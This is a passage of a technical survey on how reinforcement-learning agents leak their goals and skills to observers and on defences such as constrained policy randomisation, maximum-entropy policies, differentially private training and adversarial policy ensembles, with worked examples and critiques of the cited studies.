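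Whether this counts as a leak depends on what was meant to stay secret. A thief can use the inferred reward to find the most valuable site, but it won't help a rival who needs a reward that works in another town. Chirra and colleagues capture this difference by giving the highest grade to an inferred reward that ranks all policies as the true one does, the middle grade to one that shares only the optimal policies, and the lowest to one that does neither. The inferred reward in the example would get the middle grade.

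### Goals and private facts

When a secret has only a few possible values, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of runs in which the observer guesses correctly. With four equally likely destinations, an observer guessing at random is right 25% of the time. But if the robot takes 70% of its parcels to the hospital, an observer who always guesses the hospital is right 70% of the time without watching the robot. An observer who watched and reached 75% accuracy would then have gained very little from watching.

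Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the observer is. The posterior belief does, by giving each candidate a probability after the observations. *Minimizing the Information Leakage Regarding High-Level Task Specifications* (Hibbard, Savas and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that has to deliver supplies to C while an observer considers A, B and C as possible goals. The observer weighs each candidate by the probability that the agent's policy completes it. The paper's measure of the observer's uncertainty is the entropy of this belief, −Σ p log₂ p in bits, which is 0 when the observer is certain and 1.58 when three goals are equally likely. The agent maximises entropy by visiting all three places with similar probabilities, while still completing its true task as often as the owner requires.

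High entropy can make the true goal seem better hidden than it is. Suppose the policy reaches C, the true goal, with probability 0.9, B with 0.6 and A with 0.3. The observer then assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, with an entropy of 1.46 bits, or 92% of the maximum. Yet the observer gives the true goal a probability of one half, compared with one third by chance. The result also depends on the assumed rule for forming beliefs. If the observer learned that the owner requires a 90% chance of completing the true task, only C would qualify, and the observer would know the true goal.

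Entropy is also misleading when a defence makes the observer confident of the wrong goal, because it is then close to zero, as it would be if the secret had leaked. The probability that the observer assigns to the true goal distinguishes the two cases.

Distinguishing advantage measures how well an observer can tell two possible secrets apart. Suppose the secret is whether the robot is carrying medicine. The advantage is the probability that the observer answers "medicine" when the robot is carrying it, minus the probability of the same answer when the robot is not. Blind guessing gives 0, and perfect knowledge gives 1. If the robot takes the bridge on 70% of trips with medicine and 50% of other trips, an observer who sees only whether it crosses has an advantage of at most 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. When both loads are equally common, an observer with that advantage is right 60% of the time.

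The observer's advantage grows with repeated observations. If the load stays the same for 25 trips and the robot chooses its route independently each time, the best observer counts the crossings and answers "medicine" if there are 16 or more. Its advantage is about 0.70, and it is right about 85% of the time. Reports of the advantage therefore need to include the number of observations. The measure suits twin-world tests, in which an agent runs in two worlds that differ only in the secret.

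### Measures that need no attack

The measures described so far need someone to act as the observer. Other measures use the policy itself to calculate how much an observer could learn, under stated assumptions.

The entropy of the policy's actions is the simplest of these. It measures how unpredictable the actions are, but unpredictable actions can still reveal what the agent prefers. A robot that turns left 51% of the time and right 49% has almost the maximum entropy, yet anyone who knows those exact percentages knows that it slightly prefers left. Detecting that preference reliably would take roughly 10,000 observed turns. Chirra and colleagues proved a general version of this problem for a defence that maximises entropy subject to a minimum return. If that minimum is above the return of a random policy, an observer who knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state can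 infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly. In their tests, ten demonstrations were enough for the observer to infer a reward whose optimal policy earned almost the maximum return, even when the defence had a very low minimum.

Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, asked how accurately an observer could estimate the probabilities of an agent's moves from one state to the next. They adapted Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown number. Its inverse is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can have. Their version, transition information, covers all the moves out of a state together:

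ι = 1 / Σ p(1 − p),

where p is the probability of moving to each possible next state. An even choice between two streets has ι = 2, a 90:10 choice has ι = 5.6, and a certain move has infinite ι, because a single observation reveals it. The total information of a run adds up ι over every observed move, and a least inferable policy minimises the expected total while still reaching its target with a required probability. If every policy is certain to visit all n observed states, the observer's total squared error is at least n² divided by the expected total information.

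Because the total counts every visit, a more random policy can leak more. Three visits to a junction with an even choice leak 3 × 2 = 6, while one visit to a junction with a 90:10 choice leaks 5.6. Karabag and colleagues saw this effect on an 11 × 11 grid when they allowed long routes. A policy that maximised path entropy made the agent wander among the observed states, and the extra samples let the observer estimate its moves better.

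The measure can also miss the information an observer cares about. On a map of four regions joined by bridges, the least inferable policy varied its steps within each region but kept leaving by the same bridge. When Karabag and colleagues added a penalty for predictable exits, the agent varied its bridges, but the number of observed moves per run rose from about 82 to 98. Their error bounds assume an observer with no side information and a policy that does not change between observations.

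Shi and colleagues measure how well an agent hides a chosen fact, such as whether it ended in a secret location. Their measure, information-theoretic opacity, is the conditional entropy H(Z|Y), the average uncertainty about the secret Z that remains after the observer has seen the observations Y. The observer knows the environment and the agent's policy, so the defence does not depend on keeping its method secret. The observer sees sensor readings but not the agent's actions. An older definition of opacity counts a secret as hidden if some other run could have produced the same readings. Shi and colleagues object that a secret can meet this definition even if its probability given the readings is 0.99. The remaining entropy is then only 0.08 bits.

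They also prove with a small example that an agent can hide better if its policy has memory. The agent starts at a junction and has two steps. At each step it can wait or go, and going takes it at random to one of two rooms, where it stays. The secret is whether it ends in the first room. Each room has a sensor that identifies the agent with probability 0.5 at each step it spends there. A policy with memory can wait once and then go, so the sensors have only one chance to identify the agent. Half the time the observer sees nothing and considers both rooms equally likely, so the conditional entropy is 0.5 bits.

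A memoryless policy cannot wait exactly once, because it uses the same probabilities every time the agent is at the junction. In some runs it goes immediately, which gives the sensor two chances, and in others it never goes. The formula in the paper gives such policies at most about 0.41 bits. This matters for the least inferable policies found by Karabag and colleagues, who searched only among memoryless ones.

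Conditional entropy measures the observer's remaining uncertainty, not leakage. If the agent always waits at the junction, the conditional entropy is zero, the worst possible value for privacy, because the observer is certain that the agent is not in the first room. But this observer knows the policy and was just as certain before the run began, so the sensors revealed nothing.

In a larger grid world, sensors detected the agent 70% of the time when it was in range. The policy that Shi and colleagues found left 0.888 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible 1, about whether the agent's final location was secret. Its return was 0.313, just above the required 0.3. Fano's inequality turns such a figure into a limit on guessing. In its full form, it is

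h(e) + e log₂(n − 1) ≥ H(Z|Y),

where e is the observer's error rate, n is the number of possible secrets, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. For 0.888 bits and two possible secrets, e must be at least 0.30, so even the best observer with these sensors guesses wrong 30% of the time. The paper quotes a simpler form that gives no limit when there are only two possible secrets.

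### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A successful attack proves that at least as much information leaked as the observer recovered. A failed attack gives only a lower bound on the leakage, because the best possible observer does at least as well as the tested one and may do much better. The tested observer may have trained too briefly or used an unsuitable method. If Chen and colleagues had tried only algorithms from the wrong family, they might have concluded that the policies were hard to steal.

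Knowing about a defence does not guarantee a strong attack either. Chirra and colleagues tested a defence that mixes visits to high-reward and low-reward places against two observers who knew about the deception. Both observers grouped the places the agent visited into clusters and inferred a reward from one cluster. One picked the cluster at random, and the other picked the one where the agent spent the most time. Both did worse than ordinary IRL. Chirra and colleagues count this as evidence that the defence is robust, though they also note that the two attacks are weak. An ideal observer could ignore the extra knowledge and use ordinary IRL, so the knowledge alone cannot make it do worse. These two attacks therefore used the knowledge badly, and a better one might still beat ordinary IRL.

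The 88% figure for the delivery robot therefore applies only to the rival who was tested. If a better copier could score 80 from the same recordings of the defended robot, the defence would have removed only (98 − 80) / 43, or 42%, of the gain from watching. A study can reduce this risk by tuning several attacks and reporting the most successful. Conditional entropy avoids the problem by giving a limit that applies to every observer, but only if the observer sees no more than the model assumes. If the sensors in the grid world detected the agent 90% of the time instead of 70%, the 30% minimum error rate might no longer hold.

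## Randomising actions within a loss limit

An owner can make an agent harder to copy by having it sometimes act differently in the same situation. If the delivery robot chose these different actions without restriction, it would occasionally drive into the canal. Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP) therefore allows only actions whose Q-values are close to that of the agent's usual choice. Behzadan and Hsu sketched the idea in 2019, at the end of their paper on imitation attacks. Their pseudocode reversed an inequality, so it would have allowed only the actions that lose too much. Piazza and Behzadan corrected the error in 2021 and ran the first tests.

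### How CRoP chooses an action

In each state s, the defended agent does the following:

1. It finds its usual action, π(s).
2. It lists as candidates all other actions whose Q-value is less than ρ below that of π(s).
3. It takes π(s) with probability δ. Otherwise it picks one of the candidates, each with equal probability. If there are no candidates, it takes π(s).

Suppose the robot reaches a junction where turning left has a Q-value of 10, going straight 9.95 and turning right 9.2. With ρ = 0.1, going straight is the only candidate. With δ = 0.7, the robot turns left 70% of the time and goes straight the other 30%. The expected loss from one choice is less than (1 − δ)ρ = 0.03. Over a whole shift with γ = 0.99, the limit is 100 times as large, or 3 points.

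Piazza and Behzadan also tried two other tests for candidate actions, both of which compare an action's Q-value with the value of the previous state. One admits an action if its Q-value is no more than ρ below that value, and the other only if it is at least as high. An agent that has just made a bad move therefore has fewer candidates and plays safe, while one that has just had good luck has more to choose from.

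A drawback of the second step is that CRoP obscures only choices that matter little. At the turn onto the town's only bridge, every other action loses far more than ρ, so none is a candidate and the robot always turns correctly. An observer therefore sees the most important decisions without any noise.

### The tests on Breakout, Cartpole and Space Invaders

Piazza and Behzadan tested CRoP on Cartpole and two Atari games, Breakout and Space Invaders. Their observer copied the agent using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, the imitation method from Behzadan and Hsu's attack. This method first trains the copy on recordings of the agent, with a penalty that pushes the Q-value of each recorded action above those of the alternatives. The copy then learns from rewards in the environment while still training on the recordings. When the recordings show different actions for the same state, the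 penalty favours conflicting actions, which could slow the copy's early learning, although later practice in the environment can correct the mistakes.

The results fit that account. Copies trained on CRoP recordings generally scored below a control copy in the earlier part of training. This is evidence that CRoP delays an observer that uses default settings and does not adjust for the defence. Piazza and Behzadan tested the finished copies over only ten episodes each. No test of CRoP appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. In 2026, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* named degraded demonstrations as a natural defence against attackers who learn from recordings. It added noise to the recorded actions but attacked the unaltered controller, so its set-up cannot measure how much task performance an owner loses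 by randomising actions.

A table of step counts in the CRoP paper gives some idea of how much randomising lowers the score. In Cartpole the score is the number of steps the pole stays up, and ten episodes of this version last at most 2,000 steps in total. With one setting, the agent took a random candidate action on 946 steps and still scored 2,000. With another, it took one on 430 steps and scored 1,938, a loss of 3%. Evidently, many Cartpole actions are interchangeable for an agent that can correct itself on the next step.

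The share of random actions can be much smaller than 1 − δ because the agent often finds no candidate, so a study that reports only δ omits how random the agent was. In Breakout, with δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.02, the agent tried to deviate on 25,761 steps but found a candidate on only 12,056, so it acted randomly on 23% of all steps. In Space Invaders, with a looser limit and δ = 0.7, all 7,117 attempts succeeded, and the agent acted randomly on the expected 30% of steps.

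Breakout also illustrates Piazza and Behzadan's caveat that their limit concerns expected loss, not true performance loss. Ten episodes lasted a total of 8,450 steps with δ = 0 and ρ = 0.1, where the agent took a candidate whenever it could, compared with 51,686 steps with δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.02. A game of Breakout ends when the player runs out of lives, so the shorter games probably reflect worse play, although the table does not list scores. An agent that accepts a gap of 0.1 in estimated Q-value at nearly every step may play quite differently, even if each gap looks small.

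### How much longer copying takes

CRoP is meant to make a policy harder to copy, and Piazza and Behzadan estimate how much harder in two ways. The first assumes that the copier can recognise the usual action and can keep returning to a state until that action appears. The copier then needs an average of 1/δ observations per state. With δ = 0.7, that is 1.43, or 43% more than without the defence.

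The second estimate is much larger because it is based on the copier having to collect whole sequences of actions. If each step of an episode can go two ways, an episode of T steps can go 2ᵀ ways, and the total excludes only the sequence in which all actions are suboptimal. For T = 20, that is over a million sequences. A behavioural cloner can manage without whole sequences. The robot's choice at one junction doesn't depend on its choice at the previous one, so the copier can learn each junction separately and combine what it learned from different shifts.

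Randomisation therefore has a general limit. Suppose a policy is fixed (it stays the same across recordings) and memoryless (its action probabilities depend only on the current state). If the observer sees the state and the action, the recorded action frequencies in every state the agent visits approach the true probabilities as recordings accumulate. A clone that acts with those probabilities visits the same states equally often and earns the same return. It never reaches states that the original doesn't, so missing data about those states doesn't matter. CRoP is fixed and memoryless when it uses the Q-value gap, so with unlimited data it cannot keep a clone's return below the owner's.

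The limit would have little practical value if the clone needed an astronomical number of recordings. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved a rate for tasks with a finite number of states. Their clone copies the recorded action frequencies, and acts at random in states missing from the recordings. After N recorded episodes of H steps each, its expected shortfall against the original is at most a constant times

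|S| H² log(N) / N,

where |S| is the number of states. For an original that never randomises, the corresponding limit is the same without log(N). Randomness therefore adds at most a slowly growing factor to this guarantee.

Randomising actions adds so little because the clone doesn't have to work out which action is best. If it picks at random from the actions it has recorded for a state, its choice is a sample from the original's probabilities, so a single recording of a state is enough for the clone to match the original there on average. The proof uses this match between the clone's behaviour and the original's to show that the expected shortfall comes from episodes that reach an unrecorded state.

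Real robots rarely see exactly the same state twice, so a copier needs a model that generalises. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) extended the theory to general policy classes, including neural networks, assuming the class contains the original policy. The clone is trained with the logarithmic loss, which rewards it for giving high probability to the recorded actions and so suits an original policy that randomises its actions.

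They also found a case in which randomness can make a policy much harder to copy. When rewards arrive at every step and the policy uses the same rule throughout an episode, the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to H for a deterministic policy but can grow with H² for a random one. For an episode of 1,000 steps, copying the random policy could take 1,000 times as many recordings in the worst case. Foster and colleagues show that the growth is again proportional to H under a condition similar to recoverability, which means that no single wrong action reduces the return by much. A delivery robot that can turn round after a wrong turn comes close to meeting this condition, but one that could fall into a canal after a wrong turn does not.

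### Copying the most frequent action

A copier can sometimes do better than match the defended agent. Return to the junction where the robot turns left with probability 0.7 and goes straight otherwise. A copier who suspects CRoP can count the recorded actions and always take the most frequent one. The probability that this is the usual action depends on how often the copier has seen the robot at the junction:

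| Sightings | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of copying the usual action | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

With three sightings, the probability that at least two of the actions were left turns is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. If the copier picks the most frequent action in every state and has enough recordings, it recovers the undefended policy. The copy might then score 100 points while the owner's robot, which is still randomising, scores 97. The owner's robot performs worse on every shift while the defence is on, even though the protection weakens as the copier gathers more recordings.

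The delay is longer when δ is closer to one half. With δ = 0.55, the copier needs nearly 200 sightings to be right 92% of the time, compared with 11 when δ = 0.7. The robot deviates on 45% of its visits to the junction instead of 30%, which makes the loss 1.5 times as large, but the delay is about 18 times as long. Among values above one half, those closer to it are therefore the better choice, provided that the loss stays within the owner's limit and the policy has only one alternative in most states.

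At δ = 0.5, the copier can no longer tell the two actions apart by their frequencies. Below that, the alternative becomes the more frequent action, and more recordings make the copier more likely to choose it. With δ = 0.3, the probability of copying the usual action after 11 sightings is 0.08. A copier who knows that δ is below one half can reverse the rule and take the less frequent action, which brings the probability back to 0.92. If there are several candidates, the usual action may still be the most frequent when δ is well below one half. With three candidates and δ = 0.3, each candidate has a probability of 0.7/3 = 0.23, less than the 0.3 of the usual action.

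Misleading the copier in this way also does limited damage, because every candidate's Q-value is within ρ of the best. At the junction, a copier that always goes straight loses less than 0.1 per visit. With δ = 0.3, the owner's robot goes straight 70% of the time, so it loses 70% as much. The owner's advantage over the copier is therefore less than 0.03 per visit. Raising ρ could increase the copier's losses, but it would also increase those of the owner's robot.

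An owner can avoid the general limit only if one of its conditions does not hold. The policy could change between recordings or depend on something the observer does not see, as in hidden-variable ensembles, where the agent secretly selects one of several policies.

### Maximum-entropy randomisation

CRoP was tested as protection for a skill. An owner who wants to hide the purpose behind an agent's behaviour could instead make the agent as unpredictable as its work allows. Maximum-entropy intentional randomisation does this by maximising entropy subject to a minimum return. Chirra and colleagues trace it to a 2006 paper by Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues. A maximum-entropy policy gives every action some probability and favours the better ones, whereas CRoP treats all its candidate actions alike and ignores the rest.

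That preference reveals the reward. If a robot makes one choice among three sites with rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the maximum-entropy policy chooses each site with a probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the site's reward. The value of λ rises with the owner's minimum return, from small when that minimum is just above the return of a random policy to large when it is close to the best possible return.

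| | Probabilities of the three sites | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 2.64 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.378, 0.342, 0.280 | 1.82 |
| λ = 0 (random) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.67 |

An observer who knows these probabilities can take their logarithms and subtract the lowest from each, which gives 3, 2 and 0 when λ = 1, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0 when λ = 0.1. The ratio is 3:2:0 at any positive λ, even at λ = 0.1, where the owner has given up 89% of the range between the random and best returns.

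Lowering λ increases the number of choices the observer needs to see. The observer needs about 20 choices when λ = 1, and about 2,200 when λ = 0.1, for the estimated log-probability gap between the first two sites to be twice its standard error. This number grows roughly as 1/λ², so dividing λ by 10 multiplies it by about 100.

An agent that never randomised would reveal less, because it would always choose the first site and an observer would learn only that this site was the best. The observer could not tell whether the other two rewards were 2 and 0 or 0 and 2. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that extraction is harder when a policy exposes only discrete actions and not the confidence scores that traditional attacks rely on. A maximum-entropy policy reveals such scores through how often it takes each action.

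In tasks with several steps, the probabilities reflect future rewards as well as the immediate one, so an observer cannot read the reward directly from the logarithms. The observer can still recover how the reward ranks policies, which Chirra and colleagues prove in three parts.

First, they turn the owner's constraint into a weight. Instead of maximising entropy subject to a minimum return, the agent can maximise

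λ × expected return + entropy

and obtain the same policy, if λ has the right value. Standard results on convex optimisation guarantee that such a value exists. Any minimum above a random policy's return makes λ positive.

Second, they consider an observer who uses maximum causal entropy IRL. This method assumes that an agent maximises expected return plus entropy, and looks for a reward that would produce the observed behaviour. The true reward multiplied by λ is such a reward. The observer's assumption is exactly correct for an agent with this defence, though it is only an approximation for most agents.

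The third part uses Skalse and Abate's theorem that if two rewards produce the same policy under this objective, they rank all policies in the same order. The observer's inferred reward produces the same policy as the true reward, so it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does. The owner's minimum affects λ but not the ranking.

The proof assumes exact action frequencies. For a limited number of demonstrations n, Chirra and colleagues bound the probability that the estimate is off by more than ε. The bound's exponent is |Π| − nε², where |Π| is the number of possible policies. The bound is therefore uninformative unless nε² exceeds |Π|, and a 5 × 5 grid with four actions already has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵. The evidence that ten demonstrations can suffice therefore comes only from the experiments.

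Even with exact frequencies, the observer's success varied between tasks:

| Task | Average correlation with the true reward | Average EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated tasks | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Four Rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Cyber Security | 0.09 | 0.70 |

In Frozen Lake the agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, and in Four Rooms it patrols rooms of different value. In Cyber Security it switches between network configurations, some easier to attack than others. The correlation falls as the grids grow. In Cyber Security the observer learned almost nothing by either measure, and the randomised policy hid the reward better than the deceptive method that Chirra and colleagues propose as a replacement.

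The theorem applies to the Cyber Security task too, so the low correlation does not show that the defence is safe. The IRL program may have stopped at a poor solution, and a better one might recover the ranking from the same frequencies. A different IRL method, given only ten demonstrations, inferred a reward for this task whose best policy earned nearly the maximum return. So some of the important information was available, even if the first observer's estimate of the reward was wrong overall.

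### Noise added during training

CRoP and maximum-entropy randomisation make the working agent's actions random. A different approach adds noise while the agent learns, so that the finished policy depends less on the exact reward. Differential privacy provides a formal guarantee for this. Prakash and colleagues call two reward functions adjacent if the Euclidean distance between them is at most 1. A training method with a privacy budget of ε must then satisfy

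Pr(result | first reward) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result | second reward)

for every set of possible results, apart from a small extra allowance. A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise. With ε = 0.1, changing one reward function to an adjacent one can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000.

The study by Prakash and colleagues, presented at the AAAI conference in 2022, asked whether this guarantee keeps the reward hidden from IRL. Half of their 24 Frozen Lake maps were 5 × 5 and half 10 × 10, and they trained agents with eight private methods:

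- One method used value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value, and added noise to every update.
- Six added noise to the training of neural networks. Three of these used deep Q-learning and three used a policy-gradient algorithm.
- One used deep Q-learning with functional noise, which adds a random function to the learned values during training.

The experiments covered nine budgets (ε) from 0.1 to infinity, where infinity means no noise. With ten repeats, there were 17,280 combinations of method, map, budget and repeat, which took three weeks to run. The standard deviation of the noise varied widely. For value iteration, it was 2,080 at ε = 0.1 and 0.21 at ε = 10. For the neural networks, it was 94,229 at ε = 0.1 but 150 at ε = 0.105.

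The observer knew the environment and the whole finished policy. It used a form of IRL that finds a reward under which the policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin, while favouring small reward values. Prakash and colleagues measured the difference between the inferred and true rewards with three distances and a count of the values whose sign had changed. If the budget controlled privacy, these errors should have fallen as ε rose.

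They found no such trend. The reconstruction error was independent of the budget for all eight methods and both map sizes, and the results with noise were similar to those without it. ε would therefore not have helped an owner choose a level of reward privacy. The learning algorithm mattered more. Deep Q-learning had the largest reconstruction errors and value iteration the smallest, although most methods earned similar returns.

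Prakash and colleagues conclude that existing methods leave a serious gap in privacy. The flat curves alone don't prove that the observer learned the reward, because they would also be flat if it had done equally badly at every budget. The study doesn't compare it with an observer who knows the map but not the policy, so the errors don't show whether it learned the reward. The observer did recover some recognisable features, such as a wall of obstacles in one map and the blocks with high rewards in another, but elsewhere it mistook dead ends for valuable places.

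The result is puzzling given the guarantee. For example, the rewards 3, 2 and 0 and the reversed rewards 0, 2 and 3 are 4.2 apart, so five steps between adjacent reward functions connect them. With ε = 0.1, the probability of any trained policy can therefore differ between them by a factor of at most e^0.5 = 1.65, again apart from a small allowance, and an observer could hardly tell which rewards were the true ones. At larger budgets the guarantee is too weak to hide a ranking, but at this one it should make reconstruction harder than with no noise. If reconstruction was no harder, either the undefended reconstruction was already poor or the calculated budget did not cover everything the policy revealed.

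The repeated runs may not have been independent. The longer version of the paper reports that the inferred reward for each state had a variance of around 10⁻¹⁹ between runs, including 20 runs of value iteration with a noise standard deviation of 83. Fresh noise of that size should normally lead to different policies and different inferred rewards. Prakash and colleagues fixed a random seed so that others could reproduce the work, and this might have repeated the same noise. If so, the ten repeats are weak evidence of how much the results vary.

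Functional noise produced significantly lower returns than the other methods, and its reconstruction errors formed straight lines across all budgets. Prakash and colleagues checked for a fault in the implementation and found none. In the 2024 tests by Chirra and colleagues, its training runs also differed so widely that increasing the noise did not produce a predictable loss.

In those tests, however, functional noise hid the reward fairly well. The correlation between the inferred and true rewards averaged 0.31 in the random tasks, 0.11 in Frozen Lake and 0.09 in Four Rooms, compared with 0.98, 0.90 and 0.77 for maximum-entropy randomisation on grids of the same size. The table gives no returns for these agents, so the low correlations could be a sign of damaged policies. If the noise had stopped an agent from pursuing its reward, its behaviour would reveal little about that reward.

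An owner who needed the delivery robot to score at least 90 could train several noisy policies, test them and keep one that met the target. The test scores depend on the private reward, so choosing a policy by its score reveals more information about that reward. The privacy budget calculated for one training run does not cover this additional release.

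## Mixing several policies so that a copy of the mixture fails

A delivery robot starts at a depot on a ring road. Its customer is ten steps away in either direction, and the road looks the same everywhere except at the customer's door. The owner has two expert policies, one that always drives clockwise and one that always drives anticlockwise. Before each delivery, the robot picks one of them at random and follows it to the end. Every delivery takes ten steps, so the defence does not reduce task performance.

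A rival records what the robot's camera sees and which way the robot drives, then trains a memoryless clone, whose action depends only on the current view. The view is always the same and the recordings contain both directions equally often, so the clone picks a random direction at every step and often undoes its last move. If the customer is k clockwise steps away, the clone's expected number of remaining steps E(k) satisfies

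E(k) = 1 + ½E(k − 1) + ½E(k + 1), with E(0) = E(20) = 0.

The solution is E(k) = k(20 − k). From the depot, where k = 10, the clone needs 100 steps on average.

This defence fails if the clone can use its last move to choose the next one. In the recordings, the robot's first move can go either way, and every later move repeats the one before. A clone that follows this pattern arrives in ten steps, like the original.

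### How Adversarial Policy Ensembles train the experts

On the ring road it is obvious which two experts to mix. For other tasks, in 2020 Zhan and colleagues proposed Adversarial Policy Ensembles (APE), which trains a group of experts so that a clone of the group performs badly. The agent picks one expert for each episode, and the observer sees the states and actions but not which expert is acting.

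APE assumes that the observer uses behavioural cloning, which mixes the experts' action probabilities:

clone(a|s) = Σ p(i|s) πᵢ(a|s).

Here πᵢ is the policy of expert i, and p(i|s) is the probability that expert i is in charge when the agent is in state s. An expert that visits a state more often has more influence on the clone there. Zhan and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the last 60 visits. If one expert made 45 of those visits and always turns left, and the other always turns right, the clone turns left 75% of the time.

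In place of a minimum return for the group, the training uses a Lagrangian, which turns the constraint into the weight β, and maximises

J(group) − β J(clone),

where J is the expected return. With β = 0.6, it is worth giving up one point of the group's return if this costs the clone more than 1/0.6 = 1.67 points. In one run with this weight, the group scored −15.27 and its clone −45.18, so the objective was −15.27 + 0.6 × 45.18 = 11.84. If all the experts followed the same optimal policy, the group and its clone would both score about −9, and the objective would be only −3.6.

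The training uses policy gradients, which make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. APE's gradient has two parts. The first uses runs of the experts and improves them in the usual way. The second uses runs of a virtual clone built from the formula above. This part has its sign reversed and is multiplied by β, so actions that helped the clone become less likely. The virtual clone has no adjustable parameters, so the second part also changes the experts. If p(i|s) stays fixed, expert i's share of the change is p(i|s)πᵢ(a|s) / clone(a|s), the probability that the action came from expert i. In the example, the expert that turns left receives the whole correction for a left turn, because the other expert never turns left.

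### The test on a 10 × 10 grid

In the grid task, where every step subtracts a point, Zhan and colleagues counted at most 100 steps per episode. Over five training runs, the APE group averaged −16.24, and its clone averaged −44.27 after one million cloning steps. The clone did about as badly as the barely trained baseline, which scored −44.59.

Clones of that baseline, and of a near-optimal one, came within 0.07 points of the originals. The cloning procedure therefore worked well on ordinary policies, and something about the APE group made it fail.

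The group's own loss of 7.24 steps, which Zhan and colleagues consider small, is 80% of the optimum but only 8% of the range from the optimum to the cap. The 8% depends on the cap the experimenters chose. With a cap of 1,000 steps, the same loss would be 0.7% of the range, provided that no run had reached the old cap.

An owner paid per delivery would care more about the 80%. In 900 steps an optimal robot makes 100 deliveries, the defended robot about 55 and the clone about 20. The owner keeps a large lead over the rival but gives up almost half of its output. An owner who only needs each parcel to arrive eventually might accept that loss.

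### A theorem that predicts no gap

The ring-road defence worked because the clone could not tell where it was. In a grid world an agent usually knows its position, so a mixture should be easy to copy. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that almost any policy, including one that draws an expert for each episode, has a memoryless counterpart that visits each state and takes each action there as often, on average, as the original does. In a task with finitely many states and actions, this counterpart is the average of the experts, weighted in each state by how often each expert visits it, which is also APE's formula for its clone. Average return depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, so the clone should earn as much as the mixture.

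An analogy with road traffic helps explain the proof. If the clone splits the traffic at every junction in the same proportions as the experts combined, every road carries the same amount of traffic as before.

Suppose the robot can read the house numbers on the ring road. Only the clockwise expert ever visits the houses on one side of the depot. Once the clone has taken its first step to that side, it has only clockwise moves to copy, and it arrives in ten steps.

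The result still holds if the robot starts each delivery at a random house, so that both experts pass every house. At the house three clockwise steps before the customer, the clockwise expert makes 17 of every 20 visits, because it passes there from most starting points. The clone therefore drives clockwise there 85% of the time. The experts and the clone both need ten steps on average over all starting points. A clone that ignored the visit counts and weighted both experts equally at every house would need 70.

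Individual runs can still differ. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. If it stops on the tenth step, the equivalent memoryless policy stops with probability 0.1 at every step. That policy also takes ten steps on average, but some of its runs are much shorter or longer.

Laroche and colleagues do not discuss APE, but their theorem poses a problem for it. If the clone's return always equals the group's, APE's objective reduces to (1 − β) J(group). With β = 0.6, that is 0.4 times the group's return, so the best solution would be a group of ordinary optimal experts whose clone performs as well as they do. The results for the two baselines fit the theorem, but those for the APE group do not.

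The 100-step cap can explain only part of the gap, even though the theorem does not cover episodes that are cut short. An exact clone would take the same steps as the recorded runs, plus any steps it would take after the points where the cap stopped a run. If a share e of the recorded runs timed out, those extra steps add at most 100e to the clone's average. The recorded runs average 16.24 steps and each timed-out run lasted 100, so e is at most 16.24%. An exact clone would therefore average at most 16.24 + 16.24 = 32.48 steps, well short of the reported 44.27.

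So either the tested clone was not an exact visit-weighted average of the experts, or its observations or starting states differed from theirs. The average scores do not show which. Until someone explains the difference, the result only weakly supports Zhan and colleagues' claim that the group's demonstrations are "guaranteed to be useless" to an observer. When the observer sees the full state, hiding the choice of expert is not enough to avoid the limit on fixed memoryless policies.

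### Observers with memory

Zhan and colleagues also tried an observer with a recurrent neural network, which carries forward information from earlier steps. In this preliminary experiment, the gap between the group and its clone mostly disappeared.

There is a general reason to expect this. If a clone learns exactly how likely the agent is to take each action, given everything that has happened in the episode so far, it will produce the same runs equally often and so earn the same return. This holds even if the road looks the same everywhere or a time limit cuts runs short. The clone doesn't need to know which expert the owner picked, because its own first moves determine which expert it resembles, and it then keeps acting like that expert.

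The argument requires the recordings to contain everything relevant that the experts knew. If each expert received traffic reports that the rival could not see, the clone could not replace them with a random choice.

A clone may need very little memory. On the ring road, one bit is enough to store the last direction. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, worked out the least memory needed to reproduce a given expert. In one of their tasks, a robot briefly sees which side of an object to grasp and which of two slots to put it in, then has to wait. It needs two bits until the grasp, one until it places the object, and none afterwards.

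Learning to use those bits is harder. Li and colleagues trained 32 clones on a standard memory test that required holding two or three bits for 100 steps, and none passed the researchers' checks. These experiments did not involve a defence, but they suggest that a mixture would resist a recurrent copier better if its experts behaved differently at the start, then alike for a long time, and then differently again.

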